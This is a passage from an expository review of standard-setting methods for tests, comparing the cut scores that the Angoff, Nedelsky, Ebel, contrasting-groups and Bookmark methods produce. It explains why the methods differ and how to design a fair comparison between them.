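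With that standard error, the random-effects average for Nedelsky, −1.23, is more than five standard errors below zero. Comparisons from the same study are not really independent, so counting the eight studies instead is safer. The standard error then rises to 0.43, and the average is still nearly three standard errors below zero. The same calculation puts the borderline group average 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is not convincing with only three studies. Jaeger's method, the only one that differed significantly in the published random-effects analysis, was in a single study with panels of five judges.

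The wide intervals are useful as a description of individual comparisons. Someone who checks an Angoff cut score with a second method gets one comparison, not the average of 29. If the true differences between Nedelsky and Angoff follow a bell curve with an average of −1.23 and a standard deviation of 1.213, Nedelsky will be stricter in roughly one comparison in six, even though it is usually more lenient. The contrasting-groups method is nearly as likely to be stricter than Angoff as more lenient.

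Bontempo and colleagues put most emphasis on another finding, that the variability within methods is at least as large as the variability between them. In the fixed-effects analysis, the variation splits into 347 within the five groups of comparisons and 329 between them. The method a study compared with Angoff therefore accounts for almost half of the variation in the results, so the choice of method still matters, even though it leaves much unexplained.

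Bontempo and colleagues' within-method spread shows how much the gap between, for example, Nedelsky and Angoff varied from one test and study to another. It mixes together different tests, different panels and different versions of each method. Kaftandjieva's 2010 book summarises the finding as a comparison between using two different methods and using one method twice, but Bontempo and colleagues did not measure that. A 1980 study by Brennan and Lockwood, one of the ten, came closer to doing so. Five judges used both Nedelsky and Angoff on a 126-question test in a health-related field, and Washington reports that the results varied more between procedures than between judges. This result points the other way from Bontempo and colleagues' finding, though it comes from only five judges and one test.

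Bontempo and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They had only ten studies, too few to estimate the variance between studies reliably. Many comparisons came from the same study and were correlated. Statistical power was low, which is a particular problem for a claim that no difference exists. Three studies supplied 60 of the 92 comparisons: 24 came from a study of second-grade tests in Louisiana, 20 from a Kansas study, and 16 from Livingston and Zieky's (1983) *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods*, which covered eight schools.

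The results also change with the size of the panel. Among comparisons with fewer than 15 Angoff judges, the average for Nedelsky's method shrinks from −1.33 to −0.37. The average for Ebel's method changes sign, from 0.25 to −0.85, though only three comparisons remain. Ten of the 11 Nedelsky comparisons with larger panels come from Kansas, so the size of the Nedelsky effect, though probably not its direction, depends heavily on one state's tests.

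### Medical and other professional examinations

Effect sizes and ratios don't directly show the percentage of questions needed to pass or the number of candidates who fail, which are what a testing body has to deal with. Washington collects several older comparisons that report results in those terms. All cut scores in the table are percentages of the questions or marks on the test.

| Examination | Nedelsky cut score | Other method's cut score | Difference in points |
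|---|---|---|---|
| National examination, 1976 | 49 | 68 (Ebel) | 19 |
| General surgery certification, 1980 | 66.7 | 69.7 and 71.7 (two modified Ebel versions) | 3 and 5 |
| Calgary medical students, 1979 | 60 | 69 (modified Angoff) | 9 |
| Calgary medical students, 1980 | 63 | 77 (modified Angoff) | 14 |
| Calgary medical students, 1981 | 60 | 78 (modified Angoff) | 18 |

The 1976 study, by Andrew and Hecht, is the best designed of these. Two groups of judges each used Ebel's method on the even-numbered questions and Nedelsky's on the odd-numbered ones. The researchers later checked that the two halves were equally hard for several hundred candidates. With Ebel's method, the groups set similar passing scores of 68.4 and 67.6 percent after discussion. With Nedelsky's, their scores differed considerably, at 46.3 and 57.3 percent, but even the higher one was at least ten points below both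 Ebel scores. In an analysis of variance, the method had a significant effect on the passing score and the group did not.

Gene Glass, a prominent critic of cut scores, called this discrepancy "startling" and thought it was almost reason enough to condemn the technical work behind it. Ronald Hambleton replied that nobody should expect similar results when the procedures and the directions to judges differed.

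In Skakun and Kling's surgery study, the methods' passing scores were much closer. Eight members of the examination's test committee used Nedelsky's method and, six months later, two modified versions of Ebel's. In these versions, the organisers sorted the questions into cells beforehand, partly using data on how hard past candidates had found them, so the judges only had to make an estimate for each cell. The gap between the Nedelsky and Ebel passing scores was 3 points with one version and 5 with the other. The scores may have been close partly because the judges knew the examination well and the same people used every method, but we can't tell from one examination which of these features mattered.

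In Harasym's Calgary study, 99 percent of the 212 medical students over the three years met the Nedelsky standard, and 82 percent met the modified Angoff standard. But Harasym used the Nedelsky method on ordinary multiple-choice questions and the modified Angoff method on questions where several options could be true. Although Harasym found the two types of question statistically equivalent, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the method and how much from the form of the questions.

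The Nedelsky method gave the lower passing score in all these comparisons. Washington's dissertation states in its discussion of the two Ebel studies that Nedelsky gave the higher scores, but the figures it reports for both studies show the opposite.

### When the methods agreed

Some comparisons found little or no difference, but the reasons vary and not all of them are reassuring.

In 1982 Behuniak, Archambault and Gable tried the Angoff and Nedelsky methods on a reading test and a mathematics test in a Connecticut school district. Washington reports that the methods differed significantly on the reading test but not on the mathematics test. The judges worked in subgroups of three or four, and subgroups using the same method set different cut scores. With panels that small and inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference on the mathematics test, so the lack of a significant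 difference there is weak evidence that the methods agree.

Korte (1987), in *A Comparison of Four Methods for Setting C min. and C max*, found more substantial agreement on the reading, mathematics and reference skills tests that an American city's schools used for graduation. Korte used Hofstee's compromise method, in which judges give the lowest and highest cut scores and the lowest and highest failure rates they would accept. These limits define two points on a graph of failure rate against cut score, and the final cut score is where the line between the points crosses the curve of actual failure rates. Korte set the limits on the cut score in four ways: using Angoff ratings, contrasting groups, a borderline group, and direct questions to the judges. Korte also calculated the ordinary Angoff, contrasting-groups and borderline-group cut scores for comparison.

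The cut scores mostly showed little significant difference. The Angoff method consistently gave the highest scores, and the ordinary contrasting-groups method tended to give lower ones. Korte also found that relatively small changes in the cut score greatly changed the percentage of students who failed, so methods that agreed this closely could still disagree about whether many students passed.

Close agreement is less surprising when the methods are similar. In 1981 Saunders, Ryan and Huynh randomly assigned 118 graduate students to two versions of Nedelsky's method, one of which let judges mark an answer as "undecided". After rounding, the two versions gave identical median cut scores on the 40-question examination.

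A similar example comes from language testing, where Kaftandjieva's 2010 book compares six newer methods on tests of reading in English, using three sets of data. The Compound Cumulative and Cumulative Cluster methods gave almost equivalent cut scores, while the Basket procedure differed substantially from the other five methods. In the Basket procedure, judges decide the level of language ability at which a learner could already answer each question. Kaftandjieva had predicted that its cut scores would be too high or too low relative to the others, depending on where the boundary lay on the scale, and reports that the results support this. In a programme with several levels, the Basket procedure could therefore be more lenient than the other methods at one boundary and stricter at another.

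Näsström and Nyström (2008), in *A comparison of two different methods for setting performance standards*, judged both the Angoff and borderline group methods reasonable and trustworthy for a test with written answers, based on procedural, internal and external evidence. This judgment of the methods' quality does not mean that their cut scores were close.

### Which methods tend to be stricter

The best-supported pattern is that the Nedelsky method gives lower cut scores than the Angoff or Ebel methods. It appears in the 1998 re-analysis and in each of the professional examinations above. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) describe the same tendency in earlier studies. They also warn against concluding that Nedelsky is less accurate, because those studies had no independent measure of the correct passing score.

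Four statistics instructors used the Nedelsky, Ebel and Angoff methods to set cut scores on three course examinations, and Washington compared the resulting pass/fail decisions with students' results on separate tests of minimum competency. The average cut scores differed, but no method's decisions agreed with the competency tests better than the others'. Three examinations in one course are too few to detect anything but a large difference in accuracy, so this result does not show that the methods are equally accurate.

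The other regularities are much weaker. The borderline group method was stricter than Angoff on average in the three studies that Bontempo and colleagues could use. But Korte found Angoff stricter, and in the 1983 follow-up in the Kansas grades, which method was stricter varied by test. Ebel was slightly stricter than Angoff in Kansas but more lenient in a small study of a college English test. Most of this evidence is more than thirty years old. Neither Jaeger's review nor the 1998 re-analysis covers the Bookmark method, which Kentucky later used alongside two others.

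Neither Angoff nor contrasting groups, the two methods in the invented example, consistently gives the higher passing score. The average difference between them in the re-analysis was almost exactly zero, with Angoff higher in some comparisons and contrasting groups higher in others, as happened at the school district's two boundaries.

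## Why different methods give different cut scores

Which of two methods gives the higher cut score can vary from test to test, because the difference between them has several causes that don't all act in the same direction. The result can depend on how hard the test is, how many of the candidates are competent, and what the judges know about pass rates.

### Questions and people

Angoff judges predict how an imagined borderline candidate will answer each question, while teachers using the contrasting-groups method sort real pupils based on a year of their work. Van Nijlen and Janssen (2008), in *Modeling Judgments in the Angoff and Contrasting-Groups Method of Standard Setting*, compared how closely each kind of judgment follows the test's ability scale. Angoff judges should expect less success from the borderline candidate on harder questions, and contrasting-groups judges should be more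 likely to call abler pupils competent. Van Nijlen and Janssen used probit regressions to relate the chance of a favourable judgment to the position of the question or pupil on the scale. The judgments about pupils followed the scale more closely than the Angoff judgments, at least in the setting they studied.

When judges' estimates barely track question difficulty, an Angoff cut score can be higher or lower than another method's. A judge who gives nearly every question a probability of about 0.7, hard or easy, sets a cut score of about 35 on a 50-question test. If the test writers then replace some questions with harder ones and everyone's score drops by six points, the judge's cut score stays the same, but a contrasting-groups cut score of 34 falls to 28. Angoff judgments of this kind are therefore relatively strict on hard tests and lenient on easy ones. Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure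 for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, repeats Zieky's suspicion that many Angoff judges work roughly this way and simply express an opinion about how well a candidate should have to do.

Judges who look only at questions can also forget who is taking the test. In *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard quotes three researchers whose expert committees used the Ebel and Nedelsky methods. The committees often set passing scores that would have failed more than half of the candidates, even though all the candidates had finished accredited programmes and supervised field work, and the researchers believed that the great majority were competent. The committees would probably have noticed the problem if they had had to identify which candidates were incompetent.

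### Arithmetic built into the method

Two methods can produce different cut scores from the same judges' answers, because they process those answers differently. Hughes, Schumacher and Wright (1984) came close to isolating this effect in *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations*. They used an 862-question examination from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which certifies American doctors, and 12 medical educators, two for each of six clinical subjects. They calculated cut scores by four methods, reusing the same judgments wherever possible.

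Among final-year medical students taking the examination for the first time, the Angoff cut score would have failed 8.3 percent, the Ebel cut score 6.0 percent and the Board's own method 3.5 percent. The fourth method, Essential Content, would have failed 85.8 percent. In that method, each judge marks the questions whose content is essential, and the judge's cut score is the ability level at which a candidate has an even chance of answering the hardest of them correctly. Each judge had over 140 questions to sort, and marking a single very hard question as essential was enough to raise the cut score. One such mistake would barely change an average over all the questions.

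Nedelsky's method has a milder problem of this kind. The value it gives each question is the reciprocal of a whole number, so it can't fall between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a borderline candidate has an 80 percent chance on 30 questions and a 50 percent chance on the other 20. An Angoff judge who estimates these chances correctly gets 24 + 10 = 34. A Nedelsky judge who leaves one wrong answer on every question gets 25, and one who instead crosses out all the wrong answers on the 30 easier questions gets 40. Neither can get 34 while giving those 30 questions the same value.

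Nedelsky cut scores usually come out low, even though rounding 0.8 to the nearest available value, 1, would make them too high. This suggests that judges are reluctant to say a borderline candidate would rule out every wrong answer. Nedelsky's assumption of random guessing lowers the scores further, because a candidate who can't rule out the last wrong answer may still lean towards the right one. On tests of minimal skills, Shepard expects some judges to err in the other direction. They may feel that a competent candidate should recognise every wrong answer, and so set an unrealistic cut score of 100 percent.

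The yes/no version of Angoff allows only 0 or 1 for each question, which may explain much of the gap in the school district. If a judge answers "yes" whenever the borderline pupil is more likely than not to succeed, an 80 percent chance on every question produces a cut score of 100 percent, and a 40 percent chance produces a cut score of zero. Real tests have a mix of questions, so the distortion is milder, but it still pushes low cut scores down and high ones up.

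Suppose a pupil is more likely than not to succeed on each of 95 percent of the district's questions. If the questions follow the Rasch model and their difficulties form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, the unit of the Rasch scale, that pupil's expected score is about 80 percent. This is close to the 77 percent from the rosters at the Level 4 boundary. Under the same assumptions, 34 percent of yeses at the Level 2 boundary corresponds to an expected score of about 42 percent, which closes more than half of the gap to the rosters' 48 percent. The spread of difficulties is a guess, and a wider one would make the correction smaller. But the yes/no cut scores were too extreme at both boundaries, as this kind of rounding would make them.

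### The response probability in Bookmark

In the Bookmark method, the troublesome convention is the response probability, the chance of success that counts as "likely". The Rasch formula for turning a bookmark into an ability works for any response probability p:

θ = b + ln(p/(1 − p))

where b is the difficulty of the bookmarked question. The added term is zero at p = 0.50, 0.71 at 0.67 and 1.39 at 0.80. If the bookmark stays on the same page, moving p from 0.50 to 0.67 therefore raises the cut score by about 0.71 logits, without any change in the judge's view of the borderline candidate. On a 50-question test with the spread of difficulties assumed above, a bookmark on a question of average difficulty gives a cut score of 25 at p = 0.50, 32 at 0.67 and 38 at 0.80.

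In principle, the choice of p shouldn't matter, because judges with a firm picture of the borderline candidate would move their bookmarks to compensate. If the borderline candidate has an ability of 1, for instance, the bookmark belongs at a difficulty of 1.0 when p is 0.50 and at 0.29 when p is 0.67, and both give the same cut score.

The committee behind the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) tested whether judges do this. It brought together 42 specialists in adult education to set three boundaries on each of three literacy scales from a 1992 survey of American adults. The organisers sorted the judges by professional background and assigned them at random to nine tables, so that each table had a similar mix. Three tables worked with a response probability of 50 percent, three with 67 and three with 80. The results for the lowest boundary on the quantitative scale were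 among the most striking:

| Response probability | Median bookmark (42 questions) | Median cut score | Adults below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 283 | 51.7% |
| 67% | 10.5 | 244 | 29.2% |
| 50% | 11 | 235 | 25.4% |

The judges working with 80 percent placed their bookmarks latest, although they should have placed them earliest. A quarter or half of American adults fell below the "basic" level in quantitative literacy, depending on the instruction. The effect was much smaller on the prose scale, where the figures ranged from 14.1 to 20.6 percent.

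Each result comes from only eight to ten judges, who had discussed their bookmarks with their tablemates. Chance differences in who sat together may therefore account for some of the differences in cut scores, but are unlikely to account for most of them. At all nine boundaries, the 80 percent instruction gave a higher cut score than the 50 percent instruction, by 10.5 to 66 points. When the committee held a second session with new judges and the 67 percent instruction, the cut scores differed from the first session's by at most 21 points. Six of the nine gaps between the 80 and 50 percent instructions were larger than that.

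In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of the 37 judges correctly described the direction in which a different instruction should have moved their bookmarks. They seem to have understood the idea but been unable to apply it in the right amount, perhaps because that requires knowing how fast a borderline person's chances fall from one page to the next. A later experiment, *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, randomly assigned experts to a response probability of 0.67 or 0.80 and also found substantially different cut scores.

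A technical argument supports 0.67 if guessing is ignored. Lin explains that a correct answer gives the most statistical information about a candidate when the probability of success is (c + 2)/3, where c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. This is two-thirds when c is 0, but 0.75 when c is 0.25, a natural value for questions with four options. Lin also worries that someone could manipulate a cut score by changing the response probability.

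The booklet also limits the possible cut scores, because a judge can place a bookmark only where there is a question. If neighbouring questions are far apart in difficulty, the judge can't set a cut score between them. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, names such gaps and inconsistent ratings as the two possible sources of bias in cut scores. Using data from a national mathematics assessment, Wyse found that these biases could greatly change the percentage of students above an individual judge's cut score. Their effect on the whole group's cut score was mostly small, except at the lower boundaries.

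### How many candidates are competent

The contrasting-groups method is sensitive to the mix of candidates. Suppose that a share π of the candidates is competent, that the competent group averages μ₁ points and the others μ₀, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves with standard deviation σ. A cut score c then misclassifies this share of all candidates:

errors = π × Φ((c − μ₁)/σ) + (1 − π) × [1 − Φ((c − μ₀)/σ)]

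Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The first term counts competent candidates who fail, and the second counts the others who pass. Raising the cut score slightly adds to the first kind of error and removes some of the second. The total is smallest where the two changes are equal, which is where the curves cross once each has been scaled by the size of its group. In logarithms, this condition is

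ln π − (c − μ₁)²/2σ² = ln(1 − π) − (c − μ₀)²/2σ²

The terms in c² cancel, leaving

c = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln(π/(1 − π))

In the invented 50-question example, the averages are 40 and 28 and the standard deviation is 6, so the factor in square brackets is 36/12 = 3. If the two groups are the same size, the logarithm is zero and the cut score is 34. If 80 percent of candidates are competent, the cut score is 34 − 3 × ln 4, or about 29.8. If only 20 percent are, it rises to about 38.2. A candidate with 32 points therefore passes when 80 percent are competent and fails when 20 percent are, even though the definition of competence is the same.

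The best guess about whether someone with a middling score is competent depends on who is taking the test. When most candidates are competent, someone with 32 points is more likely to be a competent candidate who had a bad day. The borderline group method doesn't involve this guess, so if borderline candidates average 34 points, their median stays around 34 no matter how many competent people take the test.

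The two methods should therefore agree when the groups are about equal in size and differ when they aren't. Livingston and Zieky found this pattern in a study of eight schools. Teachers at every school used both the borderline group and contrasting-groups methods on basic skills tests in reading and mathematics. They also used the Nedelsky method at four of the schools and the Angoff method at the other four. The borderline group and contrasting-groups methods gave similar passing scores where teachers classed roughly equal numbers of pupils as masters and non-masters, but the contrasting-groups score shifted away from the borderline group score where the numbers were unequal.

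Livingston and Zieky also found that passing scores were higher at the schools with abler pupils, although the formula implies that a larger share of competent pupils should lower the contrasting-groups score. The most likely reason is that teachers judge pupils partly by comparing them with their classmates. If the pupils at one school score four points higher than those at another, and the teachers at both call the top half of their own pupils competent, the cut score will be four points higher at the first school. In the same study, the Nedelsky and Angoff methods gave inconsistent results across the schools. Bontempo and colleagues note that each group had only three to five judges, so some of that inconsistency is probably due to chance.

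The effect of group size becomes extreme when the two groups have similar scores. Shepard describes a New Jersey mathematics test for 11th-grade pupils, for which the researcher Koffler used contrasting groups with a more elaborate statistical rule for choosing the cut score. The scores of the pupils whom teachers called masters and non-masters overlapped so much that the resulting cut score passed everybody. This may be because the weakest pupils had already dropped out, leaving "non-masters" who would have counted as marginal elsewhere.

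The formula produces nearly the same result. If the averages in the example are instead 40 and 37, with 80 percent of candidates competent, the factor in square brackets grows from 3 to 12. The cut score drops to about 21.9, and over 99 percent of candidates pass. This cut score makes the fewest errors, because with such similar groups almost any failing candidate is more likely than not to be competent, but it is useless for a test meant to find the pupils who need help.

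Organisers can remove the effect by giving the two groups equal weight, or by using the point halfway between their averages, as the school district did. But then the cut score no longer results in the fewest errors among the people actually taking the test, so organisers have to choose between removing the effect and minimising those errors.

### Errors in the judgments

The causes so far would apply even if judges had an accurate picture of the borderline candidate, but they generally don't. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar trained experts at length to predict how hard the questions on a writing test would be, and their predictions still didn't come close to high accuracy. Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own 724 pupils would do on a 50-question science test. The estimates weren't very accurate for the pupils as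 a whole and were worse for the borderline pupils, the only ones an Angoff cut score depends on.

Judges typically overestimate how well people will do on hard questions and underestimate how well they will do on easy ones. Wyse and Babcock (2019), in *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings*, describe this pull towards the middle of the probability scale as common.

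When Angoff judges pull their estimates towards the middle, the effect on the cut score depends on where that middle is. If they pull towards their own average, the errors on hard and easy questions cancel, and the total is about right. If they pull towards 0.5, the total moves towards half marks. Suppose every estimate moves a fifth of the way to 0.5. On a 50-question test, a cut score that should be 40 becomes 37, and one that should be 15 becomes 17. Angoff will then look lenient at a high boundary and strict at a low one. The yes/no version of the method has the opposite bias.

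The medical examination study shows how much judges' errors on individual questions can cancel out in the total. Hughes and colleagues also asked their judges to predict how typical American medical graduates would do, and compared the predictions with real results. Each judge came within ten percentage points of the true figure on at most 48 percent of the questions. Yet the Angoff total predicted a score of 69.3 percent for the typical graduate, and the reference group of students actually averaged 65.4 percent.

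The Board's method used the same estimates but put the typical graduate at 60.1 percent. The researchers converted each estimate to log-odds, fitted a line relating the questions' real difficulties to these values, and found the difficulty at which success and failure were equally likely. Random errors in the estimates flatten this line. If a judge's estimates were unrelated to difficulty, the line would be level and the result would be close to 50 percent, whatever the judge thought of the graduates. For an able group, flattening lowers the result, which fits the lower figure here. Errors that mostly cancel in one method can therefore shift the cut score in another.

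Angoff judges normally rate every question on the test, including those outside their speciality. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) found that this can lower passing scores, because an unfamiliar question may look harder to the judge than it is. Hughes and colleagues avoided the problem by giving judges only questions from their own subject. The problem doesn't arise when judges assess people rather than questions.

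Teachers who sort pupils may also err by hesitating to put them in the top or bottom category. If teachers move the better Level 1 pupils up to Level 2, the average scores of both levels fall, and so does the halfway point between them. If they keep the weaker Level 4 pupils in Level 3, the boundary between those levels rises. Hesitation moves the outer boundaries away from the middle. In the school district, the roster boundaries were closer to the middle than the yes/no ones, so hesitation can't explain the gap and may have narrowed it.

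A looser match between the teachers' marks and the test scores would have the opposite effect. When some pupils are placed in a level that doesn't fit their scores, the levels' average scores move closer together. The boundaries move inward too, as long as the district's average lies between them. So the rosters may have placed the boundaries too close to the middle while the yes/no answers placed them too far out.

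### What judges know about pass rates

Before the final round of a Bookmark session, judges usually see what percentage of test takers would fall into each level if the current median bookmarks became the cut scores. The National Research Council calls this information a reality check. Contrasting-groups judges sort candidates without seeing their scores, and whether an Angoff panel gets pass rates depends on the organisers. Panels that see this information may therefore have a reason to reconsider their cut score that other panels lack, such as learning that it would fail 60 percent of candidates.

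Judges can also get information about individual questions. Bookmark judges always have some, because the booklet orders the questions by how hard real candidates found them. The medical educators in the 1984 study asked repeatedly for such data to keep them "in touch with reality". The Board had the figures, but the researchers held them back for fear of biasing the judgments.

The direct evidence suggests that feedback often reduces disagreement among judges more than it changes the cut score. In the Bookmark programmes that Lin reviews, judges' cut scores varied less after the first round, and the groups' medians stayed stable between the second round and the third, when pass rates were introduced. When Hughes and colleagues gave judges feedback on their earlier judgments, along with questions clustered by difficulty, the new estimates were more consistent but not significantly different.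 *Insights into the Angoff method* cites a study in which discussion without test results reduced disagreement among judges but brought their estimates no closer to candidates' actual success rates.

These results may not apply to a panel whose first cut score has unacceptable consequences. Shepard describes a teacher certification test in Georgia for which those in charge set a passing score at the very least a teacher could know, then lowered it by three standard errors of measurement to be safe. Teachers were in short supply, and too few candidates passed to fill the jobs, so the state replaced the standard with one that would supply the number it needed. Judges who had seen the likely pass rate might have anticipated the problem.

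Differences in feedback can also look like differences between methods. The studies that Bontempo and colleagues combined varied in what judges learned about candidates' results, so feedback may explain some of the gaps between cut scores in their analysis.

### Faults and differences of opinion

Shepard rejected Hambleton's argument that the gaps are defensible because each method defines mastery in its own way. A measurement expert may be able to work out what Nedelsky's arithmetic implies about competence, but a teacher or a school board member can't, and both methods' results carry the same label, "minimal competence". Shepard argued that if the methods do measure different things, the results should be labelled differently.

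Organisers can sort the causes by asking whether anyone could write the difference into the performance standard. Nobody would write that a borderline candidate can have a 50 or 100 percent chance of answering a question correctly but never 80 percent, so the missing values in Nedelsky and yes/no judgments are faults. Organisers can correct them by letting judges record the probability they have in mind. The pull towards the middle, the misjudged difficulty of unfamiliar questions and the gaps in a Bookmark booklet are also faults, but better training or more questions will only reduce them. Unequal feedback is easy to correct by giving both panels the same information.

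Other causes reflect real disagreement about the standard. Shepard points out that strict judges in a contrasting-groups exercise tend to classify marginal candidates as non-masters, which raises the cut score. The higher score reflects the judges' view of how good is good enough, not a fault in the method. The same is true when teachers give weight to a year of classroom work that the test leaves out, or when a panel lowers its cut score because it finds the failure rate intolerable. Such panels would have to agree on the standard before better calculations could bring their cut scores closer.

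Differences caused by the response probability and the share of competent candidates are partly legitimate choices about the standard and partly mistakes. Whether a competent person should succeed two times in three or four times in five is a legitimate choice. The National Research Council's committee thought the stricter figure suited licensing examinations, where certainty about the individual matters more, but chose 67 percent for its own survey because nothing in its data favoured another value. The mistake was that judges did not adjust their bookmarks to the figure they were given. With contrasting groups, a board may reasonably want either the fewest wrong decisions among this year's candidates or a cut score that doesn't depend on who takes the examination. It has made a mistake only if nobody noticed that choosing a formula meant choosing between these aims.

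## Running a fair comparison of two methods

Organisers who run a second method usually also change something else, such as the judges, the questions, the training or the feedback. Any of these changes can move the cut score as much as the change of method does, so the organisers have to decide on these details before judging begins.

### Choosing the second method

The easiest second method to add is one closely related to the first. Judges who have estimated probabilities for an Angoff panel need little training to give yes/no answers for the same questions, and a gap between the two cut scores probably comes from the form of the answers or the arithmetic. Agreement between the cut scores is less useful, because they may match even if the judges can't picture how a borderline candidate would handle a question, an error that affects both methods.

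A second method checks a passing score better if it relies on a different kind of judgment from the first, as contrasting groups does when compared with Angoff. Such a comparison takes more work to organise, and any difference between the two passing scores will have more possible explanations. Kampa, Wagner and Köller note in *The standard setting process* that researchers often neglect external evidence of this kind. In the comparisons they review, Angoff and its yes/no version performed as well as or better than the other methods, but most of those methods also relied on judges looking at questions.

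Both methods should cover the same questions, or equally hard sets of them. Kampa and colleagues' nine experts used yes/no Angoff for simple multiple-choice questions and a points-based version for complex ones. That is a reasonable way to build a single cut score, but it doesn't allow a comparison of the two versions, because each was used on a different type of question.

Organisers can also find out beforehand how large a gap the methods' arithmetic alone would produce. Olsen and Smith (2008), in *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting*, describe a simulation by Reckase, who gave imaginary judges an intended cut score and added errors to their judgments. Angoff recovered the intended score reasonably well, while Bookmark typically came out half a unit too low on the ability scale. On the 50-question test from earlier, half a unit near the middle is worth about five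 points. Schulz disputed the result, citing data in which a variant of Bookmark showed no systematic bias. Even so, a simulation with the test's real question difficulties takes little work and can reveal a gap that the judges did not cause.

### One panel or two, and in what order

If one panel uses both methods, a strict judge is likely to be strict twice, and much of that strictness cancels out of the gap. Suppose that individual judges' cut scores have a standard deviation of σ under each method, that a judge's two cut scores have a correlation of ρ, and that each panel has J judges. Ignoring any influence the judges have on one another, the standard error of the gap is

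same panel: √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/J)

separate panels: √(2σ²/J)

With σ = 5, ρ = 0.6 and J = 10, these come to 1.4 and 2.2 points. The single panel is more precise and uses half as many judges.

When the same judges use both methods, their memory of the first result can influence the second. A judge who has just seen a total of 31 can steer the second method towards 31, on purpose or not. Olsen and Smith mention a study by Mills in which the Angoff and contrasting groups methods gave consistent cut scores on several test forms, and add that the same judges made both sets of ratings. Using separate panels avoids this problem, but differences between the two groups of judges can then affect the comparison.

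A common compromise is to have two panels each use both methods, in opposite orders, as an international licensing programme did with Angoff and Bookmark. Suppose method B's cut score is d points higher than method A's when order has no effect, and tiredness adds s points to whichever cut score the judges set second. The panel that starts with A finds a gap of d + s, the panel that starts with B finds a gap of d − s, and the average of the two gaps is d.

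Reversing the order doesn't remove the effect of memory, though. If judges pull their second result a fraction k of the way towards their first, both panels will find a gap of d(1 − k) instead of the real gap, d. With k = 0.5, a real gap of 6 points shows up as 3 points in each panel, and the agreement between the panels makes the wrong answer look reliable. The remedy is to report the results of the first sessions separately as well, since memory of the other method can't have affected them.

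### The same standard, training and feedback

Pitoniak's comparison for the American accountants' examination is a good model for much of this. All 16 judges first met as one group, took a ten-question practice test, and discussed a description of the minimally competent accountant that the examination's board had already adopted. They then split into two panels of eight, balanced by sex and years of experience, and each judge kept a copy of the description.

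The panels used Direct Consensus and Item Cluster in opposite orders. In Direct Consensus, judges say how many questions in each group of 7 to 11 a borderline candidate would get right, see the running total, and try to agree on a cut score. In Item Cluster, they look at about 20 candidates' answers to each group of questions and rate each candidate from "hopeless" to "exceptional". Pitoniak showed the judges real candidates' results after the first round of each method. Direct Consensus doesn't require this, but otherwise only Item Cluster would have had the benefit of the data.

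A fair comparison can give the two methods different amounts of training time. The morning panel needed 50 minutes of training and practice for Item Cluster and a ten-minute introduction for Direct Consensus, yet the judges found the Direct Consensus training slightly better. A sensible rule is to train judges until they can do a practice task correctly.

Some differences are part of the methods themselves. The Direct Consensus judges knew their cut score when they left the room, while the Item Cluster judges had to wait for the calculations. Organisers who want to compare the methods as people normally use them should keep these differences. If they want to compare only the rating tasks, they should hide the cut score from both panels or show it to both.

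### Why one panel per method is not enough

Even with all of this in place, a comparison with one panel per method has a basic flaw. Each result combines two things:

cut score = overall average + effect of the method + effect of the panel

When two panels each use a different method, the difference between their passing scores combines the difference between the methods with the difference between the panels. No calculation can separate the two from that single number.

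Suppose two panels use method A on a 50-question test and set cut scores of 31 and 35. Two other panels use method B and set 34 and 38. The averages are 33 and 36, so method B looks 3 points stricter. With only one panel per method, the gap would have been 3, 7, −1 or 3 points, depending on which panels were used. A gap of −1 would have made method A look stricter.

With two panels per method, the organisers can at least see how much panels vary. The results for method A lie 2 points either side of their average, which gives a variance of (2² + 2²)/(2 − 1) = 8, and method B's variance is the same. The average of two panels has a variance of 8/2 = 4, so

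standard error of the difference = √(4 + 4) = 2.8

The 3-point gap is barely larger than its standard error. With so few panels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9 to 15.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the method variance. The two averages, 33 and 36, have a variance of 4.5. Differences between panels alone would produce a variance of 4, which leaves 0.5 for the methods, compared with 8 for the panels.

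If each panel had used both methods, the conclusion would depend on how the four scores pair up. If one panel had given 31 and 34 and the other 35 and 38, the gap would be 3 both times, which would be decent evidence of a small, steady difference between the methods. If the pairs were 31 with 38 and 35 with 34, the gaps would be 7 and −1, and the average of 3 would mean very little.

### An agreement with one panel each

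Olsen and Smith's own study illustrates the problem, although its result looks reassuring. They set a passing score for a 120-question certification test for home inspectors. Eight judges used a modified Angoff method at a meeting in Minneapolis, and five others used Bookmark a month later by audio-conference, with a different leader. The passing scores were 85 and 81, which Olsen and Smith describe as very similar.

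The standard errors Olsen and Smith report, 3.9 for Angoff and 2.5 for Bookmark, combine to about 4.7 for the difference. Their results are therefore compatible with anything from Bookmark being 5 points stricter to Angoff being 13 points stricter. This range doesn't account for the change of leader or the move from a meeting room to a conference call. Olsen and Smith had decided beforehand to count overlapping ranges as support for the hypothesis that the methods agree. Small panels make this test easier to pass because they produce wider ranges.

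The two methods also came to agree only after the first round. In that round, the Angoff panel's average was 62 and the Bookmark panel's was 81. The Angoff judges then saw where their ratings differed, discussed their reasons, and raised their average by 23 points, almost six times the final gap between the methods. The Bookmark average stayed at 81.

Olsen and Smith's Bookmark figure is also the average number of questions before the bookmark, without the usual conversion to an expected score. With the spread of difficulties assumed earlier, converting it would have given about 71 at a response probability of 0.50, or 87 at 0.67. They gave their judges no specific probability, so neither figure is clearly right, and the gap could have been as large as 14 points. Olsen and Smith acknowledge most of the design's limits, including the small panels and the lack of judges in common.

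### How much panels differ

The largest differences between panels in this literature come from North Carolina. In 1980 Jaeger and three colleagues had separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counsellors set passing scores on the state's test. According to Linn, the share of pupils who would have failed ranged from 9 to 30 percent in reading and from 14.4 to 71.1 percent in mathematics, depending on the panel.

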